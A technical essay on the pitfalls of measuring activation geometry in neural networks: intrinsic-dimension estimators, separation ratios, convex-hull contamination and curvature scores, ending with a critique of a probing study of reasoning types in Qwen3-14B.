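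For example, suppose the nearest neighbour is at distance 1 and the neighbour ratio is 1.10. If this ratio were typical of the cloud, TwoNN would give 1/log 1.10, or 10.5. The squared distances are 1 and 1.21. If noise adds 3 to both, they become 4 and 4.21, and the ratio drops to √(4.21/4), or 1.026. The estimate rises to 39, although the underlying structure has not changed. (Adding a constant to all squared distances would leave the neighbour weights in t-SNE unchanged.)

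Using farther neighbours helps because their distances are larger compared with the noise, but in high dimensions they are not much farther away than near neighbours. In the same example, the squared distances to the 32nd and 64th neighbours would be about 1.94 and 2.21 without noise. Noise adds 3 to each, giving an estimate of about 26, better than 39 but still far from 10.5.

Huang and colleagues measured this trade-off on their 24 manifolds. They compared DANCo with a version that replaces its first-neighbour distances with the ratio between the distances to the fifth and tenth neighbours. On clean data, DANCo had the lower error, 6.8% compared with 9.4%. When the noise was 10% of the typical distance to the tenth neighbour, DANCo's error rose to 11.4%, while the other version's was 9.2%. At 40% noise, the errors were 27.7% for DANCo and 17.6% for the other version.

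Chun and colleagues tested a different remedy, computing the corrected participation ratio inside a small ball. They simulated neurons that respond to a few underlying variables through sine functions, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. TwoNN greatly overestimated the dimension. As the ball shrank to a handful of points, the corrected local estimate approached the true value, while the uncorrected one ended up too low. The corrected estimate was also much smaller than TwoNN's on recordings from macaque visual cortex.

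The remedy needs two recordings of the response to each input, with independent noise. It multiplies an activation from one recording by an activation from the other, so that the noise averages out. This works for a brain, which responds a little differently each time. An artificial network normally gives the same vector whenever it receives the same input, so a second recording adds nothing. Its activations do vary weakly in many directions because of details of the input that the researcher doesn't care about. This variation affects distances in the same way as random noise, but repeating the input can't remove it.

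### The number of neighbours

The number of neighbours can affect an estimate as much as the choice of estimator. Huang and colleagues cite maximum-likelihood estimates that ranged from 26 to 43 for ImageNet photographs and from 7 to 13 for MNIST digits, depending only on how many neighbours were used. Newer methods based on diffusion models, a type of image generator, give 66 to 152 for individual MNIST digits.

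Comparisons between groups are safer when every group has the same number of points, because neighbours are farther away in a smaller sample. In a 10-dimensional cloud, a point's tenth-nearest neighbour is about 26% farther away among 1,000 points than among 10,000. Even with equal numbers, a group whose points are more spread out has larger neighbourhoods. Reporting estimates for several numbers of neighbours at least shows whether the ranking of layers or groups depends on the number used.

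### Vectors from the same text

The estimators assume independent points, but successive vectors from one generated text are not independent, and this can make the estimates badly misleading. Suppose each vector in a sequence has 4,096 coordinates and equals the previous one plus an independent random step in all directions. This random walk has no low-dimensional structure, so a low estimate of its dimension would be wrong.

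Steps in so many dimensions are almost at right angles to one another, so the squared distance between two vectors grows in proportion to the number of steps between them. The number of vectors within distance r of one in the middle of the sequence is therefore proportional to r², as it would be on a two-dimensional surface. The maximum-likelihood estimator with 20 neighbours gives about 2.4, and Gride with the 32nd and 64th neighbours gives about 2.0.

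TwoNN estimates about 80 dimensions for the same sequence, because a vector's two nearest neighbours are almost equally far from it. They are usually the vectors just before and just after it, each one step away, and their distances differ by about 1%. A sequence with no structure can therefore appear to have 2 dimensions or 80, depending on which neighbours are used.

A random walk can therefore produce estimates below ten, like those that *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* reports for successive states along a text. The drop from layer to layer in that paper could have a similar cause. If successive states become more alike in later layers, a cloud of fairly separate points becomes more like a path, and the estimate may fall. A good null comparison for each layer would be a random walk with the same number of steps and step sizes as the real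 text.

The correction to the participation ratio also fails when vectors are dependent. For example, 50 questions might have 30 nearly identical vectors each, so that the 1,500 vectors carry little more information than 50 would. If the true participation ratio across questions is 100, the corrected estimate is only about 34. The correction removes pairs of a vector with itself, but not pairs of a vector with one of its 29 near-copies, which make up about 2% of all pairs.

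Taking one vector per text avoids both problems. To study states within a text, researchers can take many texts and exclude neighbours from the same text, though the estimate then describes the arrangement of all the texts rather than a single path.

### Coordinates with very large variance

A single coordinate can dominate the distances between points. Suppose a cloud of points varies equally in 100 directions, with variance 1 in each, so that its participation ratio is 100. Adding one coordinate with variance 100 lowers the participation ratio to about 4. Nearest-neighbour estimates can fall for the same reason, as they did in Ansuini and colleagues' brightness experiment.

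Researchers often respond by standardising, which means dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, but the result depends on which directions serve as coordinates. For example, a two-dimensional cloud with a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second has a participation ratio of 1.02. Standardising makes the two variances equal and raises the ratio to 2.

Rotating the same cloud by 45 degrees is equivalent to choosing different axes. Each coordinate now has a variance of 50.5, and the two are almost perfectly correlated. Standardising divides both by the same number, so the cloud keeps its elongated shape and the participation ratio stays at 1.02.

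Normalising whole vectors also changes the result. When Huang and colleagues adjusted photographs of koalas to have the same brightness and contrast, DANCo's estimate rose from 25 to 72. Removing brightness and contrast is a decision about which variation counts, even though they may be irrelevant to what a photograph shows. Normalising the lengths of activation vectors is the same kind of decision, so a researcher should report results with and without it.

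### Changing coordinates without changing the network

The choice of axes matters because it is partly arbitrary. In many language models, one can rotate the vector that passes between layers and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it without changing the model's outputs. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (August 2026) argues that researchers should treat a measurement as a property of the function the model computes only if it gives the same result before and after such a change.

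Rotation preserves every distance, angle and covariance eigenvalue. It therefore does not change the estimates from TwoNN, the maximum-likelihood estimator, Gride or the participation ratio, unless the coordinates are standardised first.

The study instead examines parallel analysis, a method for deciding how many principal components to keep. It shuffles the values within each coordinate independently, which preserves each coordinate's variance but destroys the correlations between coordinates. After repeating this many times, it counts how many of the real components, starting from the largest, have more variance than 95% of their shuffled counterparts.

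This count depends on the choice of coordinate axes. Suppose all the points lie on a line. If the line runs along one axis, shuffling that coordinate only reorders the points, so the shuffled variance equals the real one and the method finds no components. If the line runs diagonally across three axes, shuffling breaks the correlations and lowers the largest variance, so the method finds one component. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* proves this for an example with only 40 points.

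The experiments used five models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, and passages with and without the evidence needed to answer a question. For each model, the study applied five rotations and checked that the outputs stayed the same. In a typical comparison, the component count changed for 79% of passages. The changes were mostly small, with a median of 2 components, and the median count fell from 39 to 37. Even so, in 26% of cases the rotation changed whether a score based on these components classified the passage as containing the evidence.

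Repeating the analysis with different random shuffles but no rotation changed 74 of 1,200 counts and none of the verdicts, so random variation between shuffles doesn't explain the result. To rule out standardisation as the cause, another test only centred the vectors. Rotation then left the eigenvalues unchanged but still changed 1,141 of 1,200 counts, so the shuffled reference must be responsible.

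The paper itself notes that these results are about component counts, not intrinsic dimension. They matter for intrinsic dimension mainly because shuffling each coordinate is an obvious way to produce structureless data for null comparisons. The paper also proves that, if any rotation is allowed, no procedure that uses only the data can at once keep the exact values in every coordinate, give consistent results under rotation and change the correlations between coordinates. A Gaussian reference with equal variance in all directions avoids this problem because it doesn't keep the exact values.

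Rescaling a unit, like rotating the activations, can preserve a network's function. Many image networks use ReLU units, which pass positive values on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If we multiply such a unit's output by 1,000 and divide the weights applied to it by 1,000, the network still computes the same function. But this stretches the activation cloud along one coordinate, as in the earlier example of the narrow strip.

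Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different TwoNN estimates at the same layer, even though the true dimension is identical, because the estimate depends partly on how each network scales its units. Still, separately trained networks have similar layer profiles, which suggests that training tends to produce similar relative scales. If so, the profile describes how trained networks typically arrange their activations, and a researcher would need other evidence to show that the function requires this arrangement.

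## What separation ratios, hull contamination and curvature scores measure

Researchers also measure whether groups of inputs occupy separate parts of an activation cloud, and how much the cloud bends. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, which uses several of these measures together in an experiment on Qwen3-14B, gives formulas for a separation ratio, hull contamination and a curvature score. All three are easy to calculate for clouds where the right answer is known in advance, such as a flat plane or a single group with random labels.

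### The separation ratio

The centre of a group is the average of its vectors, and its radius is the average distance of those vectors from the centre. The separation ratio is the distance between two groups' centres divided by the average of their radii. If the radii are 3 and 5 and the centres are 8 apart, the ratio is 8/4, or 2.

The separation ratio is another form of an older measure, the Davies–Bouldin index. *Mixed Data Clustering Survey and Challenges* (2025) defines the index using a similarity for each pair of groups, which is the sum of their radii divided by the distance between their centres. The index averages each group's highest similarity to any other group, so lower values mean better separation. With only two groups, there is only one similarity, and the index equals 2 divided by the separation ratio.

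The silhouette score is calculated from distances between points, without using group centres. For each point, let a be the average distance to the other points in its own group and b the average distance to the points in the nearest other group. The point's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, so a point with a = 2 and b = 8 scores 0.75. The average over all points lies between −1 and 1, and a value near zero means that points are, on average, hardly farther from the nearest other group than from their own.

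Suppose two equally large groups are round Gaussian clouds with a variance of 1 in every direction. The lowest error that any classifier can achieve then depends only on the distance between the centres:

| Separation ratio | Davies–Bouldin index | Silhouette, 1,000 dimensions | Lowest error, 4 dimensions | Lowest error, 1,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.002 | 46.3% | 5.7% |
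| 0.2 | 10 | 0.01 | 42.5% | 0.08% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.06 | 31.9% | practically 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.18 | 17.4% | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.42 | 3.0% | practically 0 |

At a ratio of 0.2, the centres of two round clouds are 0.38 standard deviations apart in 4 dimensions, where the groups are almost indistinguishable, and 6.3 apart in 1,000 dimensions, where they are almost perfectly distinguishable. The gap widens because a cloud's radius grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, as distances between points do. The standard deviation along the line between the two centres stays at 1, and only spread in that direction makes classification harder.

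The same effect can hide a clear separation. If two groups differ by 6 standard deviations in a single coordinate, their ratio is 7.5. Adding 999 coordinates unrelated to the groups lowers it to 0.19, although a classifier that ignores the new coordinates still misclassifies only 0.13% of points. *DCSI* (2023), which compares measures of separability, describes the general problem that adding irrelevant dimensions makes distances within groups more similar to distances between groups.

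A change in the ratio from one layer to the next may therefore come from a change in irrelevant variation. *Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares the layers of robot-control models using the silhouette score, the Davies–Bouldin index and the Caliński–Harabasz index, which compares the spread between groups with the spread within them. In the Gaussian example with n points per group, the Caliński–Harabasz index is about n/2 times the square of the separation ratio. The same ratio determines all three indices in that example, so their agreement would add little evidence.

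#### Two random halves of one cloud

If we split a single round cloud at random into two groups of n points, the true separation is zero, but the measured ratio is about √(2/n). In D dimensions, each group's centre is about √(D/n) from the true centre, so the two centres are about √(2D/n) apart. Dividing by the radius, which is about √D, cancels D.

With 200 points per group, random labels give a ratio of about 0.10. With 50 points per group they give 0.20, and a true ratio of 0.20 in 1,000 dimensions would mean nearly perfect separation. When the groups do differ, the squared measured ratio is about the squared true ratio plus 2/n, where n is the number of points per group. One can subtract 2/n from the squared measured ratio, or compare the measured ratio with the ratios from many random shuffles of the labels. Shuffling also works for clouds that aren't round.

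The silhouette score has almost none of this bias. It leaves out each point's distance to itself, so with two random groups, a and b have the same expected value and the average score is close to zero. With three or more random groups, the average falls slightly below zero because b is the smallest of several averages.

When an algorithm has chosen the groups, a fair comparison would run the same algorithm on a cloud without groups instead of using random labels, because splitting such a cloud can itself produce a high separation ratio. Cutting a one-dimensional Gaussian at its midpoint, for example, gives a ratio of 3.3, even though the points are densest at the cut.

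#### Groups that differ in shape or size

The ratio can also be zero for groups that are easy to tell apart. Suppose two round clouds in 1,000 dimensions have standard deviations of 1 and 1.5 in every direction. If they share a centre, the ratio is zero. But vectors in the first cloud are about 31.6 long and those in the second about 47.4, with a spread of roughly 1 in each cloud's lengths, so length alone identifies the group.

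The silhouette score can also miss the separation between long, thin groups. If two parallel strips are 100 units long and 1 unit apart, most distances within a strip are much larger than the gap, so both measures are near zero. *Composite Silhouette* (2026) adds that differences in density, and especially in group size, can distort the average score.

Group sizes are often very unequal. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, asked language models 12,293 factual questions and divided the wrong answers into two kinds. Some drew on a learned association with the subject, as when a model answers that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, and others did not. Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 errors based on an association and 7,381 other errors. An average silhouette over all these points would give the last group 60% of the weight,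 so it could look good even if the other two groups overlapped completely.

The vectors for correct answers and for errors based on an association overlapped heavily. On Llama-3-8B, existing methods for detecting false answers scored between 0.48 and 0.69 on these errors, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They scored between 0.86 and 0.93 on the other errors, whose vectors were more separate from those of correct answers. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the geometry reflects whether the model is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether the answer is true. A single measure of separation between "true" and "false" answers would have combined the two kinds of error.

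### Convex hulls in many dimensions

The convex hull of a group is the set of all weighted averages of its points, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For example, the hull of three points is a triangle. Hull contamination is the share of the other groups' points that fall inside a group's hull, and a low value is supposed to show that the groups do not mix.

Hull contamination works on a line. The hull of 200 points is the interval from the smallest to the largest, and another point from the same distribution falls outside it with probability 2/201. If we split one group at random into two, contamination is therefore about 99%, as it should be.

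In 5,000 coordinates, 200 points normally form a simplex, the many-dimensional counterpart of a triangle. The simplex lies in a flat 199-dimensional subspace, just as three points in a room lie on a plane. A new point that varies independently in all 5,000 directions has probability zero of landing exactly in that subspace, because it would have to match it in the other 4,801 dimensions. Exact contamination is therefore zero for any assignment of labels, including a random one. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same argument for any case with more dimensions than points, and concludes that computing the hull is useless there.

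In high dimensions, a convex hull needs a very large number of points before it is likely to contain a new one. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points scattered evenly in a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull if there are fewer than 2^(d/2)/d points, and almost surely inside if there are more. The theorem describes a limit, but its formula gives a rough scale of 26,000 points in 40 dimensions, 670,000 in 50, and 11 trillion in 100. *On the expected number of facets for the convex hull of samples* (2024) finds that other distributions also need exponentially many points, though heavy-tailed distributions need the fewest.

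#### Why low intrinsic dimension does not help

The number of points needed depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the data, not on the data's intrinsic dimension. Activations have an intrinsic dimension far below 5,000, but that alone doesn't make the theorem matter less for them. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with points from a one-dimensional curve that winds through more and more dimensions, and the number of points needed still grew exponentially. When they placed a four-dimensional Gaussian cloud in larger and larger spaces, the extra coordinates made no difference.

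No point on a circle is a weighted average of other points on it, so contamination is zero however many points there are and however they are labelled. The same is true of a sphere in any number of dimensions, so scaling all the activation vectors to the same length guarantees that exact contamination is zero.

Balestriero and colleagues also checked real activations. They ran a million training images and 100,000 test images from ImageNet through a trained ResNet-18, selected some of the layer's 512 coordinates at random, and counted the test images whose activations fell inside the hull of the training activations. With 10 coordinates, 90% of the test images fell inside, compared with 26% with 20 coordinates and 1% with 30. Both sets contain the same kinds of photographs, so a good measure of mixing should have stayed high in all three cases.

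The hull is more useful after the data has been reduced to a few dimensions. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022), almost all test samples fell inside the training hull when a network compressed the data to 2, 4 or 8 dimensions, and about half did at 16. But the contamination then depends largely on how many dimensions the researcher chooses.

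Distance from the training hull can distinguish between images even when all of them lie outside it. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) considers CIFAR-10 photographs with their pixel values randomly shuffled. Test images lie outside the training hull with or without shuffling, but the shuffled ones are orders of magnitude farther away.

### The nearest-neighbour substitute

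*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* replaces the exact hull with a distance rule. For each point from another group, the rule finds the distance to the point's 25th nearest neighbour in the group under study. It counts the point as inside if this distance is at most the 90th percentile of the distances within the group.

This rule responds to shuffled labels. Suppose the percentile comes from the distances between the group's own points and their 25th neighbours. Then 90% of the group's own points pass the test by definition. If the labels are random, the other groups' points are no different from the group's own, so about 90% of them pass too. If the groups are far apart, almost none do. Unlike with the exact hull, a contamination near zero is therefore evidence of separation.

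The measured contamination depends on the percentile used as the threshold. With random labels, it would be about 50% at the 50th percentile and about 99% at the 99th. The rule could also be read as taking the percentile from the distances between all pairs of points in the group. These are mostly larger than distances to the 25th neighbour, so in a high-dimensional cloud nearly every point would pass under random labels. A contamination of 20% is therefore hard to interpret without the value for shuffled labels under the same rule.

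Contamination can be high even when groups are not mixed. In the two round groups in 1,000 dimensions, with a separation ratio of 0.2 and 200 points each, about 65% of one group's points count as inside the other, although a flat boundary can separate the groups with 0.08% errors. This happens because the offset between the centres adds about 40 to squared distances of around 2,000, which is less than the normal variation between points. Some points lie farther out than others, so the squared distance from a point to its 25th neighbour varies by about 45.

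When groups differ in spread, the rule's result also depends on which group's points are tested against the other. In the example of two clouds with the same centre, every point of the tighter cloud counts as inside the wider one, because it is closer to the wider cloud's points than they are to one another, but no point of the wider cloud counts as inside the tighter one. Averaging the two results would give about 50% and hide this difference.

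### Linear separation of small samples

A linear probe can completely separate two groups with a flat boundary if and only if their hulls do not touch. As described earlier, a probe can fit any labelling of a small sample perfectly in this many dimensions, so perfect training accuracy is no more informative than an exact contamination of zero. Even with 10,002 points in 5,000 coordinates, half of all possible two-label assignments are still linearly separable.

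Held-out accuracy avoids this problem and can also detect differences that barely change the separation ratio. Suppose we have 200 points from each of two round groups in 5,000 dimensions, and the groups' centres are 3.5 standard deviations apart, a true separation ratio of 0.05. The measured ratio would be about 0.11, hardly more than the 0.10 expected from random labels. But if we assign new points to whichever group's measured centre is closer, we will classify about 79% of them correctly. The best possible boundary would reach 96%, and the difference comes from errors in locating the two centres.

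Good held-out accuracy does not imply that the points form clusters. *DCSI* points out that two linearly separable classes can touch, in which case they are not two clusters in the sense of dense regions with a gap between them. For example, if we scatter points evenly over a square and label the left and right halves, a probe will classify almost every new point correctly even though there is no gap between the halves.

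### The curvature score

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* computes the curvature score at a point by taking the point's nearest neighbours and finding the principal directions of that patch. The score is 1 − σ₁²/Σσ², where the σ are the patch's singular values. If we centre the patch first, σ² is proportional to the variance along each direction, so the score is the share of the variance that the first direction leaves unexplained.

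For a curve, this makes some sense. A straight line has all its variance in one direction and scores 0, and a bent curve has some variance in a second direction. But a flat surface also has variance in a second direction. These are the scores for evenly scattered points when there are enough of them to measure the variances accurately:

| Patch | Does it bend? | Curvature score |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | no | 0 |
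| Flat disc | no | 0.50 |
| Flat 20-dimensional ball | no | 0.95 |
| Arc covering 57° of a circle | yes | 0.02 |
| Half of a circle | yes | 0.16 |
| Whole circle | yes | 0.50 |
| Cap of a sphere, half as wide as the sphere | yes | 0.51 |

A flat 20-dimensional patch has the highest score in the table, and a strongly bent arc has almost the lowest. A curve scores as high as a flat disc only when it closes into a full circle. Bending a disc into part of a sphere raises its score by only 0.01.

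The curvature score depends mostly on the manifold's dimension, d. In a small, evenly filled patch, variance is spread equally over d directions, so the first direction explains 1/d of it and the score is about 1 − 1/d. *Integral Invariants from Covariance Analysis of Embedded Riemannian Manifolds* (Álvarez-Vizoso, Kirby and Peterson, 2018) proves the underlying result. In a patch of radius ε, the variances along the manifold are all the same multiple of ε², apart from curvature corrections of order ε⁴. The variances at right angles to the manifold also depend on curvature and are of order ε⁴. As the patch shrinks, the effect of curvature on the score therefore disappears, leaving 1 − 1/d.

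Researchers also use the same quantities to estimate dimension by counting local components. *Vector Diffusion Maps and the Connection Laplacian* (2011) uses such a count, with a threshold of, for example, 90%, and treats curvature as a nuisance that can push the count above the true dimension. A 90% rule applied to variance classifies a patch with a curvature score below 0.1 as one-dimensional.

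The score also depends on the scale of the neighbourhood. *The Shape of Data and Probability Measures* (2015) gives an example where the smaller of two local variances is 0.908 times the larger at a fine scale and 0.025 times at a coarse one. The paper describes this as a change from dimension 2 to dimension 1. The curvature score for the same data would fall from 0.48 to 0.02.

The number of neighbours affects the score even when the scale does not. A centred patch of 25 points has at most 24 directions, so one of them must carry at least 1/24 of the variance and the score cannot exceed 0.958. Chance differences between directions also inflate the largest variance. For 25 points from a flat 20-dimensional Gaussian cloud, the score is about 0.84 on average, instead of the 0.95 that equal variances would give. Two groups with different curvature scores may therefore differ only in local dimension,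 or may have the same local dimension if the researcher used different numbers of neighbours.

### Measuring curvature itself

A simple fix is to find the intrinsic dimension d first, then measure the share of variance outside the first d directions. This share is zero for the flat disc and about 1% for the cap of the sphere in the table. The share grows with the square of the patch's radius. The fix needs the right value of d, because variance along any manifold direction left out is counted as curvature.

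Multiscale singular value decomposition obtains d and the curvature together by repeating the decomposition over a range of radii. Singular values along the manifold grow in proportion to the radius, those due to curvature grow with its square, and those due to noise follow neither pattern. *LatentGandr* (2026), which uses the method to explore image generators, gives an example in 100 dimensions where the nine largest singular values belong to the manifold, the tenth comes from curvature and the other 90 are noise.

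Noise can easily exceed the curvature term. If each of 5,000 coordinates in the cap example contains noise with a standard deviation of 1% of the patch's radius, the total noise variance is about as large as the variance along the surface. The share of variance outside the first two directions then rises from about 1% to about 50%. *Iterated Diffusion Maps for Feature Identification* (2015) shows the same problem for a doughnut-shaped surface in 30 dimensions, where a small amount of noise produces singular values larger than those due to curvature.

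Subtracting an estimate of the noise only partly solves this. *Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) notes that noise also affects which points fall into a neighbourhood. The noise in the selected points therefore has a different distribution from the noise in all points, so the corrected variances can still be biased.

#### Changes in the tangent space

The flat space that best matches a manifold near a point is its tangent space, such as the line that touches a circle. On a flat manifold the tangent space is the same everywhere, and on a curved one it turns from point to point. *Curvature of high-dimensional data* (Chen, Latifi Jebelli and Rockmore, 2025) uses this turning to measure curvature. For two nearby points at distance s whose tangent spaces differ by an angle θ, the curvature is 2 sin(θ/2)/s, and the measure averages this over neighbours in all directions. A plane gives 0, and a sphere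 of radius r gives 1/r in any number of dimensions, so the measure passes the test that the curvature score fails.

We have to estimate the tangent spaces, usually with principal component analysis on small patches, and errors in the estimates always look like curvature. Suppose a surface is flat and has one dimension fewer than the space around it, so a single perpendicular direction describes each tangent space. If our estimate of that direction is off by a random 0.02 radians towards each dimension of the surface, the typical error in the angle is 0.035 radians for a 3-dimensional surface and 0.14 for a 50-dimensional one. With neighbours at a distance of 0.1, the estimated curvatures are about 0.35 and 1.4 respectively, although the true value is 0. Averaging over more neighbours doesn't help, because angles can't be negative and so the errors don't cancel.

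Chen and colleagues found this upward drift in simulations on noisy spheres of 3, 5 and 10 dimensions. They argue that in high dimensions, a simple estimate can have almost no chance of falling near the true curvature. They also point to bias in earlier work on a different kind of curvature. That bias grew with the noise and the number of dimensions in tests with an ordinary sphere placed in spaces of up to 100 dimensions.

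Chen and colleagues correct for this error by modeling it. They estimate how noisy the tangent spaces are, then calculate what distribution of curvature estimates each true curvature would produce, and choose the true curvature that best explains the observed estimates. This gave much more accurate results on spheres of up to 12 dimensions. But the formula covers only spheres with one dimension fewer than the surrounding space, which is far from the case of a group of activations with perhaps 20 intrinsic dimensions among 5,000 coordinates. They leave extending the formula to future work.

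#### The second fundamental form

A manifold with many dimensions may bend differently in each direction, so a single number cannot describe how it bends. The second fundamental form describes this completely. Near any point, a manifold is the graph of a function over its tangent space, just as a hill is a height above level ground. The second fundamental form consists of that function's second derivatives at the point. *Efficient Weingarten Map and Curvature Estimation on Manifolds* (2019) estimates the same information from how fast the directions perpendicular to the manifold turn as one moves along it.

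One way to estimate the second fundamental form is to fit quadratic functions to the points in a neighbourhood, one for each direction at right angles to the manifold. For a 20-dimensional manifold, each function has 231 coefficients: one constant, 20 slopes and 210 second derivatives. Each fit therefore requires at least 231 neighbours, all close enough for the quadratic approximation to hold. A group of 200 activation vectors has too few points for a single fit, even if we use the whole group as one neighbourhood.

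Theoretical results also suggest that larger samples would help little in high dimensions. *Non-Asymptotic Rates for Manifold, Tangent Space, and Curvature Estimation* (2017) proves that no method can estimate curvature reliably for all manifolds that have only two continuous derivatives, so estimation requires assuming at least three. According to *Continuum Limits of Ollivier's Ricci Curvature on data clouds* (2023), the error for a d-dimensional manifold with three derivatives shrinks like n^(−1/d) as the number of points n grows. Neighbour distances shrink at the same rate, so halving the error in 20 dimensions again takes about a million times as many points. Assuming a fourth derivative reduces that to about a thousand times as many, but researchers cannot check that assumption from a few hundred activation vectors.

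## Whether separate groups reflect computation or the source of the data

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, by Subramanyam Sahoo and three colleagues (June 2026), tested whether a language model represents three types of reasoning differently. Deduction draws conclusions that must follow from given rules, induction generalises from examples, and abduction looks for the best explanation of some evidence. Nearly every measure of separation gave a clear result, but the cause was still in doubt.

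Each type of reasoning had 250 items, all from a different benchmark than the other types. The deductive items came from LogiQA 2.0, whose logic problems have a passage and four answer options. The inductive items were four-option science questions from ARC-Challenge. The abductive items came from αNLI, which gives two observations and asks which of two hypotheses explains them better. The model, Qwen3-14B, answered 86% of the items correctly.

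At each layer, the experimenters trained a linear probe to predict the type of reasoning from the vector of the last prompt token. Accuracy on held-out items was near chance in the early layers and reached 100% at layer 32 of 40. At that layer, the separation ratio was above 1 for every pair of groups, hull contamination was below 1.5%, and a UMAP plot showed three clean clusters. With about 200 points per group, random labels would give a separation ratio of about 0.1 and a contamination of 90% or more, so the groups are separate.

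The rise in accuracy from layer to layer is weak evidence about reasoning. Every prompt ends with the same words, "Your reasoning and answer:", so the last token has the same vector in every prompt before the first layer, and a probe on that vector can do no better than chance. Accuracy would then rise in later layers for any property of the prompt that attention carries to the last position.

### The dimensions of the three groups

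Sahoo and colleagues also ran TwoNN on each group, using only the items that the model had answered correctly. The number of items follows from the model's accuracy on each benchmark (73.2%, 93.6% and 91.2%). The typical neighbour ratio in this table is the geometric mean that corresponds to each estimate, and the standard error is the estimate divided by the square root of the number of items:

| Group | Items | Estimated dimension | Typical neighbour ratio | Standard error |
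|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive (LogiQA) | 183 | 20.6 | 1.050 | 1.5 |
| Inductive (ARC) | 234 | 28.5 | 1.036 | 1.9 |
| Abductive (αNLI) | 228 | 33.6 | 1.030 | 2.2 |

The difference of 13 dimensions between the deductive and abductive groups means that second neighbours are 5% farther away than first neighbours in one group and 3% farther in the other. The gap between the deductive and inductive groups is about 3.3 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. The gap between the inductive and abductive groups is only about 1.8 standard errors.

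These standard errors assume that TwoNN's model fits the data. The formula in the paper keeps the largest ratios, so a few near-duplicate questions can lower the estimate substantially. If a group of 183 items had a dimension of 28.5 but included two pairs of near-duplicates, with each of those four items twice as far from its next neighbour as from its near-duplicate, the estimate would fall to 20.2. Checking for near-duplicates, or fitting a line to the smallest 90% of the ratios, would show whether a similar effect explains the low deductive estimate.

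Curvature scores also differed between the groups. Since the curvature score depends mostly on local dimension, it adds little to the TwoNN result.

### Why removing the benchmark had to reduce accuracy to chance

Each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so reasoning type and benchmark are perfectly confounded. Sahoo and colleagues chose this design deliberately because it is common in the field. A probe trained to predict the benchmark also scored 100%, which was inevitable because the two sets of labels divide the items identically.

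To find out what the probe had relied on, they used ridge regression (a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients) to predict the activation vectors from each item's benchmark, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They then subtracted the predictions and trained a probe on the residuals. It scored about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They concluded that format explains the entire separation and that no geometry specific to reasoning remains.

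But the regression would have produced this result whatever caused the separation. A regression that is given each item's benchmark can predict the average vector for that benchmark. Subtracting the prediction moves all three groups to the same centre, apart from the slight shrinkage. *LEACE* (2023), which introduces a method for erasing information from activations, proves that when all groups have the same mean, no linear classifier can have a lower loss than the best constant prediction. The theorem covers the logistic loss that Sahoo and colleagues used to train their probes.

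For example, suppose Qwen3-14B had a direction that represents the type of reasoning, and the deductive, inductive and abductive items averaged 0, 5 and 10 along it. The regression would learn these three averages from the benchmark labels and subtract them, leaving all three groups with an average of 0. The probe would then fail even though the model had represented the types of reasoning.

Neuroscientists sometimes make this subtraction deliberately. *Representation of color, form, and their conjunction* subtracted each condition's average pattern of brain activity so that a classifier could use only differences in covariance. It did not treat removing the difference between the averages as evidence of where that difference had come from.

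A different erasure method would have led to the opposite conclusion. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) study how to remove a sensitive attribute from image data while keeping the information needed for a permitted task. They point out that after erasure with LEACE, a probe scores at chance on the same data by construction. Their own method removes only differences in the attribute among items with the same task label. In the reasoning experiment, each of the three reasoning types comes from a single benchmark (all deductive items come from LogiQA, for example), so there are no benchmark differences within a type to remove. Their method would therefore leave the data unchanged and the probe at 100%. He and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring every combination of label and attribute to occur in the data.

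Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that a regression on the benchmark may remove genuine signal along with the format. They suggest regressing out only the number of options and the response length, but leave that analysis to future work.

The suggested analysis would still be hard to interpret. Every abductive item has two options and every other item has four, so regressing out the option count also removes the difference between the average abductive vector and the average of the rest. The model writes its response after the experimenters record the vector, so the type of reasoning could affect the response's length. If deduction takes more steps and leads to longer answers, regressing out length would remove part of a real difference in reasoning.

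#### The number of answer options

The paper also reports that a classifier given only the number of options reached 33.3% accuracy, and describes this as evidence that option count partly separates the types. But guessing would also achieve 33.3%, and the correct figure should be about 67%. A classifier that labeled every two-option item abductive and every four-option item deductive would be right about all 250 abductive items and all 250 deductive ones, or 500 out of 750. A classifier with a constant input would score exactly 33.3%, so the software may have recorded the same option count for every item.

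The comparison of the two four-option benchmarks is more informative. The probe still separated these 500 items almost perfectly, so the groups must differ in more than the number of options. LogiQA prompts include a passage while many ARC prompts contain only a question, and the benchmarks also differ in topic and vocabulary. Any of these differences, or a difference in reasoning, could be enough for the probe to separate the items.

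Even a model that had no representation of reasoning types would need to represent the words of a logic problem differently from those of an everyday story. Format and topic are therefore sufficient to explain the 100% accuracy, so the experiment's design alone justifies the authors' warning against reading it as evidence of distinct types of reasoning. But the experiment doesn't show that format explains everything, because it cannot separate the effects of format and topic from those of reasoning type.

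### The reasoning traces

Sahoo and colleagues support their conclusion with two other analyses. In the first, they wrote a short description of each type of reasoning, such as applying a known rule step by step. They converted these descriptions and the reasoning the model wrote before each answer into vectors, then assigned each piece of reasoning to the description with the highest cosine similarity. The result matched the intended type in 42.5% of cases, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They take this to mean that the model reasons in largely the same way on all three benchmarks.

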